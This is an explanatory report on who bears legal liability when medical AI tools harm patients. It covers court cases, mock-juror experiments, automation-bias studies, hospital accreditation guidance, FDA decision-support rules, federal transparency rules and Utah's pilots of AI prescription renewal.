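She could also claim that the hospital was negligent, for example because it bought the tool without testing it or ignored complaints about wrong doses. Hospitals already have to check doctors' competence before letting them practise and periodically afterwards, and her lawyers could argue for a similar duty to check software. Judges may hesitate, because few hospitals have the expertise to test a language model. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals worried that making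 hospitals investigate products could raise costs without making patients safer. The court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants.

### The developer

Since the 1960s, US courts have held makers of defective products strictly liable. The patient has to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, but not that the maker was careless. However, courts have often treated software as a service or advice instead of a product. If her court did the same, she would have to prove negligence. The EU's new liability rules avoid this problem by counting software as a product.

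The developer would also blame the doctor. Makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, a rule known as the learned intermediary doctrine. The developer could argue that it displayed a warning to verify every summary, and that the doctor caused the injury by failing to do so. The patient's lawyers could answer that a warning to check everything is of little use when the product is meant to save doctors from reading everything. They might do better to challenge the design, since the developer could have linked each dose to the line in the record it came from.

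Federal approval can block such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bars many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices go through a lighter review that gives much less protection from lawsuits, and a tool that only summarises records may never have gone to the FDA, so this defence probably wouldn't help the developer here.

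Contracts determine how the defendants divide the cost. A developer's licence often disclaims responsibility for the AI's output, but a hospital can negotiate. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) suggests that developers agree to pay for errors in the output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. Even under that contract, the developer and the hospital could dispute whether the forty units resulted from an output error or from misuse by a doctor who didn't check.

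### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, inside and outside healthcare. Few of the decisions concerned AI, and courts didn't appear to distinguish it from ordinary software. Plaintiffs struggled when they could show that a program had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. Such a flaw is harder to identify in a language model, because even the developer may be unable to explain why the model produced a particular output.

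Two of the cases resemble the woman's. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the software for entering treatment orders could set a start time that physicians hadn't intended. A trial judge ruled for the developer, partly because the software met government standards. An appeal court revived the claim because experts had testified that the software fell short of other standards, and because a 2009 complaint about the default start times could have alerted the developer to the danger, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). If another hospital had already reported wrong doses in summaries, the woman could also argue that the developer had reason to know of the danger.

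A clinic in Albertville, Alabama, had licensed a heart-screening program from the company HeartWise. Its software classified Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, as normal, and he died weeks later. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, decided on 26 May 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama held that the claim against the doctors could go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The ordinary negligence claim against the developer failed because its licence left final medical decisions to the doctors.

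Sampson never signed that licence. The court treated it as evidence of which duties the developer had taken on, not as a waiver of his rights. The result is still harsh for patients, because two companies can write a contract that determines whom a patient may sue. This is one state court's decision, and Mello and Guha note that other courts have let negligence claims against software developers proceed.

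Since that review, the law has become more contested but not much clearer. *Hogan Lovells' AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still finds little case law on patients injured through AI and no clear framework for suing developers. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, is more confident that courts are holding AI companies responsible. Some decisions outside medicine support him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a chatbot that a 14-year-old had used before his suicide, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The company later settled, so no jury ruled on the claims.

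Precedent is lacking partly because most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and partly because these cases are hard to prove. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may be unable to learn how an AI product works, propose a safer design, or prove that it caused the harm. Proof is even harder if a hospital doesn't save an AI-generated summary, because the language model may write a different one if someone runs it again. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that doesn't keep or disclose such evidence.

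### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have turned to experiments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

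Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
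|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave the nonstandard dose | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would give standard care to be safe, whatever the AI recommended. The experiments suggest that this would help them little. Doctors who overruled nonstandard advice and gave the normal dose were rated about the same as those who accepted the advice, and slightly worse in the 2020 sample. The lay groups rated doctors highest when the AI recommended standard care and the doctor gave it.

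The effect in the US appears to have weakened. In 2020, accepting standard advice scored 1.9 points higher than rejecting it, but in 2023 the gap was 0.7 points. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that Americans now defer less to AI.

These results only partly fit the insulin case. The chemotherapy AI used a patient's file to recommend a treatment, and jurors might see that recommendation as a kind of expert opinion. The summary tool misreported a number that anyone could have looked up. Jurors may be less forgiving of a doctor who relied on a copying error than of one who trusted an expert, but neither experiment tested this.

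### The radiologist and the missed bleed

The best-known jury experiment tests the opposite case, in which the AI was right and the doctor disagreed with it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave each of 1,334 US adults one of two fictional lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the share who found that the radiologist had breached their duty of care.

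| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the case didn't mention AI | 56.3% | about 65% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | about 65% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are not | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got no significant protection from blame when the AI also missed the abnormality. When the AI had found it, more participants blamed the radiologist, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. In the brain-bleed case, the share was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. The effect of the 1% figure is less obvious, but participants may have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if a system that rarely misses one had missed it.

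A fifth group read that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its alarms were false. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said people tend to assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". He said telling them about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it.

In a follow-up published in March 2026, the team tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected how people judged a missed diagnosis. All 282 participants read about the same bleed, which the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it. The share who found that the radiologist had failed in their duty was 74.7% in the first version and 52.9% in the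 second, according to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second reading from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

Unlike real jurors, participants in these experiments read a short text, heard no expert witnesses, and decided alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how an AI's output changes people's first reactions than of how often doctors would lose at trial.

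### Blame for following and for ignoring

Together, the court cases and experiments suggest that doctors face legal risk both when they follow incorrect AI output and when they depart from correct output. In the insulin example, a doctor who accepts forty units faces the argument from *Sampson* that doctors should check what software tells them. If the summary instead correctly gives fourteen units, but the doctor misremembers the dose and orders forty, the woman's lawyer could show the jury the correct dose on the screen. The radiology experiments suggest this would make the doctor look worse than if the same mistake had happened in a hospital without AI.

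Radiologists who think an AI's alarm is false can protect themselves from liability by ordering another scan instead of explaining the disagreement, but the scan can add to the patient's bills. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive never to disagree with AI, and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

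Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* also found that mock jurors consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a perception that the person using the technology controls it.

### A claimed error rate in Texas

If error rates can sway jurors and persuade hospitals to buy software, their accuracy matters. In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software did much the same job as the tool in the insulin example. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time so that its software could summarise patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer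 than one per 100,000.

The attorney general's office investigated under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and concluded that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It paid no fine but agreed that, for five years, it would either explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises or have an independent auditor assess the figure. Over the same period, it would also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

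A hospital could hardly have checked the claim. Even if it reviewed 300,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The measured rate also depends on what counts as "severe" and on who looks for errors. Listing a dose as forty units instead of fourteen would surely count as severe, but a reviewer who didn't open the medication list would mark that summary as correct.

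The clear advantage of consumer protection law over malpractice law is that the state can act before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't need to prove that a particular error injured a particular patient, and the doctor's failure to check is no defence to a charge of false advertising. But, as with the FTC and privacy promises, the case depends largely on what the company has said. Paxton would have had a much weaker case against a developer that advertised no error rate. The settlement also paid nothing to patients, and it set no precedent because no court ruled on the facts.

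### Does a human reviewer make the system safe?

A doctor who knows the patient will catch some of an AI's errors, but experiments suggest that reviewers miss many, especially when they see the AI's answer first. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias. Developers and hospitals often answer worries about wrong outputs by saying that a clinician reviews them, and the licence in *Sampson* relied on the same idea.

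Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better with wrong suggestions, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to under 50%.

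Explaining an AI model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem of clinicians following its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. A good model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Adding images that showed what the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

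Qazi and colleagues ran a small trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw language model advice with planted errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw correct advice.

All three teams planted the errors, so their results show how well people catch mistakes but not how often current systems make them. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen a thousand correct summaries has little reason to doubt the next one. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, one of them has a wrong dose, and doctors catch four out of five of these errors. A wrong dose would get past a doctor about once every five days. A pharmacist or nurse might stop some of these, and the hospital might have made more dosing errors before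 it had the tool, so a fair test would compare dosing errors with and without it.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) recommends interfaces that make clinicians justify agreeing or disagreeing with the software. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result works on a similar principle. In the follow-up jury experiment, this made the radiologist look more careful, but the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the study is evidence of lower legal risk but not of better care. Reading the source first is less practical for AI summaries, because a doctor who has read the whole record no longer needs a summary. A hospital could instead require doctors to open the source for a few dangerous items, such as insulin doses and allergies. This would take less time and would have caught the mistaken forty units.

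Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who co-wrote the review of court cases, points out in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that keeping a person involved may also make hospitals and clinicians more likely to be liable, because the error may lie in how the person and the computer worked together. A hospital that adds a reviewer for safety might therefore add a defendant who is easier to blame than the software.

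### Dividing the responsibility

The AMA argues that whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). An AMA issue brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November 2026 the AMA also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use a tool as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by its errors.

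In the insulin example, this would move much of the blame to the developer that built the tool and to the hospital, if it made doctors use the tool. The hospital might accept this if the tool prevented enough injuries elsewhere. If it now pays for a third of malpractice injuries and would pay for two-thirds under the new rule, it would save money only if AI cut the number of those injuries by more than half.

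The AMA represents doctors, whom its proposal would protect, and the proposal could leave patients worse off. If a legislature shielded the doctor while courts still treated software as a service and honoured licences like HeartWise's, the woman might have nobody to sue. Legislators could avoid this by making developers and hospitals liable first. A shield could also give doctors less reason to check a dose, and the doctor is the last person with both the record at hand and the authority to change the order. Hospitals want vendors to take more of the responsibility. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and answer for them.

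Other proposals tie responsibility to how much of the work the AI does. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* sorts medical AI into four levels. Doctors would bear more responsibility when they keep more control over the decision, and less when the software is harder to understand. Where an AI acts without a doctor, as Utah is testing with prescriptions, doctors would bear little responsibility.

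The scale works badly for the insulin case. Its lowest level covers tools that extend the doctor's senses by presenting objective facts, and the doctor is fully responsible for what the patient hears as a result. A record summary looks like that kind of tool, but the doctor trusted the forty units because the software seemed only to repeat the record. A scale based on formal control can therefore put all the blame on a doctor who had the authority to overrule the software but no reason to suspect it.

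Aiersilan proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. This matches how such errors happen, since the woman would not have been hurt if the software had been right or the doctor had rejected its mistake. But software has no money to pay damages and no medical licence to lose, so a court that held the pair responsible would in practice hold the doctor responsible. In Bagave and colleagues' version, the developer's team shares accountability with clinicians, so the patient would also have a company to sue.

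US law can already hold people and companies liable together, under a rule called joint and several liability. In states that allow it, the woman could collect her full damages from any defendant found liable, who could then try to recover the others' shares. She wouldn't have to wait while the hospital and the developer argued over their contract. Many states have restricted the rule because a defendant with a small share of the blame may end up paying for everyone.

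## US hospital guidance on AI: the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

US hospitals mostly decide for themselves how to check an AI tool before staff rely on it, because no agency licenses medical AI the way a state licenses doctors. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published voluntary guidance for doing this. It asks hospitals to form an AI committee, test tools on their own patients' data and keep monitoring them. Many small hospitals lack the staff for this work. From 28 December 2026 they will also have less information, because companies that sell patient-record software will no longer have to disclose how they built and tested the predictive tools in it.

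### An accreditor and a coalition

The Joint Commission is an independent non-profit, founded in 1951, that evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. Although it isn't a government agency, its standards carry great weight because hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit founded by clinicians, with nearly 3,000 member organisations that include health systems, patient groups and companies whose products the hospitals would be checking.

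The two bodies announced their partnership on 11 June 2025 (Joint Commission (2025)) and released the guidance on 17 September. The Joint Commission's chief executive, Jonathan Perlin, said it would help healthcare organisations "self-govern with AI", according to CHAI (2025).

### What the guidance asks of a hospital

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the law scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, summarises the guidance's seven elements. The last column of the table applies each element to the tool that misreported the diabetic woman's insulin dose.

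| Element | What the hospital should do | For a tool that summarises records |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Form a committee of leaders, clinicians, and IT, compliance, safety and privacy staff; report to the governing board | The committee approves the tool, and the board hears about the wrong dose |
| Privacy and transparency | Set rules for data use that comply with HIPAA and state law; tell patients about AI that affects their care, and get consent where relevant | Decide whether to tell patients that software prepared their doctor's summary |
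| Data security | Encrypt data, restrict access, keep audit logs and plan for incidents | Record who opened which summary |
| Quality monitoring | Get test results from the vendor; keep testing after deployment, more often for tools closer to patient care | Compare a sample of summaries with the full records every month |
| Safety reporting | Send confidential, de-identified reports of AI incidents to independent bodies | Report that the tool turned fourteen units into forty |
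| Risk and bias assessment | Document risks, test on local data and audit regularly for bias | Check whether errors are more common for patients who need an interpreter |
| Education and training | Train staff for their roles and document each tool | Teach doctors to check doses against the medication list |

The guidance leaves many details to hospitals, including when to tell patients about AI: "When appropriate, patients should be notified when AI directly impacts their care". Palmieri and colleagues call this a surprisingly hard line, because doctors don't normally ask permission for each device they use, and wonder whether every radiology report would need a notice about AI. But the wording is loose enough to let a hospital tell patients nothing about a summary tool. State recording laws often set a firmer rule for AI scribes.

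Shared safety reports could be the most useful element of the guidance. A hospital that finds one wrong dose can't easily tell whether it was a fluke, but the same error at ten hospitals suggests a fault in the product. However, hospitals gain little by reporting, and the guidance doesn't bind the vendor that would have to fix the fault.

### The certification that followed

The guidance is non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). On 1 June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification to go with it (Coronis Health, *First of Its Kind*). The certification's standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Hospitals and health systems can apply, including critical access hospitals, which are small and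 mostly rural (24x7). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, was the first to earn the certification and announced the award on 29 July.

William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that organisations at any stage of AI governance can adopt the certification, which limits what a patient can infer from it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that the programme does not certify individual products. A certified hospital could still be using a summary tool that misreports doses, though it should be more likely to notice the errors.

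In Bovens's terms, the Joint Commission could be a powerful forum, because a hospital that lost its accreditation would lose much of its income. But when Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Commission had not made the AI guidance part of accreditation, and a hospital faced no penalty for not seeking the separate certificate. The guidance may have more effect in court, where it could influence what a judge or jury expects of a careful hospital.

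### Why the work falls to hospitals

Hospitals rely on state licensing boards to test new doctors' medical knowledge, and Palmieri and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent. The FDA concentrates on AI that works without a physician's involvement. Reviewing everything else would require a much larger FDA budget and far more evidence from vendors.

CHAI proposed to fill part of the gap with a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that a private coalition with many industry members would become an unofficial regulator and protect the largest vendors from competition.

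The worry that CHAI favours large vendors is reasonable, but the present arrangement may favour them too. A hospital that can't test a new company's product will be tempted to buy whatever its current supplier of record software offers. Thousands of hospitals may also test the same product separately or not at all. In New Zealand's public health service, by contrast, one national expert group reviews each tool.

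### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

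- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

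In January the FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that offers only one recommendation. Such software is still technically a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency gives examples but, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes, doesn't explain how it will decide when only one option is appropriate.

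Using AI does not by itself make software a device (Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026)). A general-purpose language model with no medical purpose therefore doesn't become one just because a doctor asks it a question. If a company builds the model into a product for treating patients, whether the software is a device depends on what each function does. The FDA's guidance doesn't discuss language models, so their treatment in the table below is inferred from its examples of other software.

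| Task for the language model | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a record for a doctor | Exempt if the doctor can check the basis | The FDA lists patient summaries as decision support |
| List possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results | Exempt on the same condition | The doctor chooses among options |
| Name one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Only one option is appropriate |
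| Interpret a chest X-ray | Device | It analyses an image |
| Raise an alarm about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Device | The doctor has no time to review the basis |
| Watch a continuous glucose monitor for low blood sugar | Device | It analyses a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
| Tell a patient how much insulin to inject | Device | The user is not a health professional |

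The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data and validation studies behind a recommendation, and that the software point out missing information about the patient. A language model is trained on so much text that a doctor can learn little about a particular answer from a description of the training data. The model can write an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

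AI summaries of a patient's record are easier to check because the software can link each statement to its source in the record. A tool that recommends a treatment would need to show the guideline or study it relied on and how it applied to the patient.

The exemption assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. The FDA treats urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption partly because of automation bias. But the mammography experiment showed that professionals often follow wrong suggestions even when they can see the evidence, so an exempt tool can still cause harm.

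AI scribes mostly fall outside this debate. The FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, though Covington (2026) says it remains unclear how the agency views the full range of these tools. In one of the FDA's examples, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. The agency doesn't plan to enforce device rules against this software, but would if it analysed the scan itself.

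### The end of the AI "nutrition label"

More than 96% of US hospitals use federally certified health record software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), required software companies to disclose facts about their AI as a condition of certification. Under its HTI-1 rule, certified software that included a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its accuracy and the plan for monitoring it. The companies also had to manage the tool's risks.

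*HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Mintz, 2024) quotes the rule's definition, which covered models that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, recommendation or analysis. The definition seems broad enough to include some language model tools.

ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, whereas the December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 (Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still drops the AI disclosure requirements. Under the certification programme, companies will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT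 Compliance*. The old requirements formally remain in force until 28 December.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts the first point but argues that the disclosures were mainly for hospital committees and purchasing teams, which needed the information to choose a tool and later to check whether it performed as promised. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same argument.

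The FDA exempts many of the tools that the disclosures covered, which weakens the argument about the agency. A developer that wants the exemption still has a reason to describe its data and testing, because the FDA recommends doing so under the fourth condition. But the recommendation is non-binding, and a developer can decide that its product is exempt without first showing anyone the evidence.

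### What a contract can secure

A hospital can still obtain the same facts by making their disclosure a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update.

The hospital needs access to logs of what the software received, which version of the model ran, what it produced and what the clinician changed. Without them, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the forty units came from the summary or the doctor. The contract should also entitle the hospital to the vendor's performance data, including errors that other customers have reported.

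Records from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation show how often clinicians disagreed with the AI. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

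The second term is notice of changes. A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight, and a test that the hospital ran in March is weak evidence of how a model installed in June will perform. The contract could require 30 days' notice, time to test the new version and a right to go back to the old one. A vendor may resist because it would have to run several versions at once, and because some updates fix urgent faults. An exception for urgent fixes, with immediate notice, would address the second objection.

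Limits on data reuse come third. The vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify patient data, so the hospital has most of its bargaining power before it signs. It could refuse reuse, or allow the vendor to use corrections to improve this product but not to train other products. It should also specify when the vendor will delete recordings and drafts.

The fourth term sets out who pays when the tool harms a patient. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals pay for misuse, but this works only if the logs show which of the two caused the harm. A start-up's promise to pay is also worth little if it has no insurance.

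A large health system can insist on such terms, but a hospital with 25 beds may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or do without the product. Patients don't take part in the negotiation, although the terms may disadvantage them, as *Sampson v. HeartWise* showed.

### How many hospitals test their AI

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used AI or predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, figures that Palmieri and colleagues cite. Only about 40% of all hospitals therefore both used such models and had tested their accuracy locally. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Among hospitals using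 models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their record software.

ONC's own analysis of the 2024 survey was more favourable. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after deployment. Use was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones. These results are self-reported, and a hospital could answer "yes" whether it audited every model yearly or checked one model once. The surveys also mainly concern models that predict risks. A sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis, whereas someone has to read the record to find an error in a summary.

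### The World Health Organization's division of duties

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, generative systems that can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance divides the work among three parties. A developer builds the general model, a provider (here a software company, not a healthcare provider) adapts it into a health product, and a deployer, such as a hospital, puts it to use. One company may play more than one role.

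Under this scheme, the maker of a general language model should involve clinicians and patients in its design and test it for well-defined tasks. Deployers should avoid using a model in unsuitable settings and should warn users about its errors. The WHO also gives governments a large role, recommending that a regulator assess and approve models intended for healthcare, and that independent auditors examine widely used ones after release and publish their findings.

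In the insulin example, the WHO would want the companies behind the summary tool to answer for their parts of it before the hospital bought it. The Joint Commission guidance reaches those companies only indirectly, by advising the hospital to request their test results. Both documents are voluntary, and many countries lack a regulator that could do what the WHO recommends. The WHO's division of duties is still better, because it makes the companies that hold the evidence responsible for producing it.

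### Local testing and its limits

The best argument for hospital governance is that a tool can work well in one place and badly in another. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that the record-software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. At Michigan's hospital it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, much worse than the developer had reported. A central laboratory that used another hospital's records might not have found this. A hospital committee can also switch off a tool the day a nurse reports a wrong dose, whereas a regulator may need months.

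But Michigan is a large academic centre with its own researchers, and nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues expect smaller hospitals to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances. Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few admissions to test a tool quickly. To be about 95% confident that a summary tool makes a severe error less than once in 1,000 summaries, a hospital has to check about 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital with 100 admissions a day could collect them in a month, but one with five would need about 20 months, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model.

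Small hospitals could solve this by pooling their results, but vendors would have to tell them when they are all running the same version. Each hospital would still need to check some things itself, such as whether the tool reads its medication lists correctly and whether its doctors open the source before ordering insulin. A pharmacist could check both with a few dozen records, which would catch a frequent fault but might miss a rare one.

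## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Utah lets companies apply for temporary relief from state rules that block their AI products, including the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs. Under this scheme, Doctronic has been testing software that renews existing prescriptions since January 2026. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that it could test software that issues new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, doctors first approve every prescription, then review prescriptions after the software issues them, and finally check only a sample. Doctronic's early results are encouraging, but doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch. The samples planned for later are too small to detect rare harms reliably.

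### How the state suspends a rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

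The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also excused the software from some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients a medical record. In return, Doctronic must follow its safety plan, report every month and protect the state agencies from claims arising from its work. If it breaks the terms and can't fix the problem, it loses the waiver.

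In Bovens's terms, the state has partly replaced one forum, the licensing system, with another that can shut the pilot down. The new forum has a conflict, because the office's stated aims include both protecting the public and fostering innovation.

### Renewing a prescription with Doctronic

Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes lives in Utah and needs to renew her prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. She verifies her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a prescription data network, for a newer prescription. It asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent lab tests, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If it approves the renewal, her pharmacy gets a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI. If it finds a problem, it refers her to a doctor. The renewal costs $4, according to the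 law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The software can't change her dose, and it can't renew her insulin because Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. Its original list of 191 medicines had no controlled substances but included antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.

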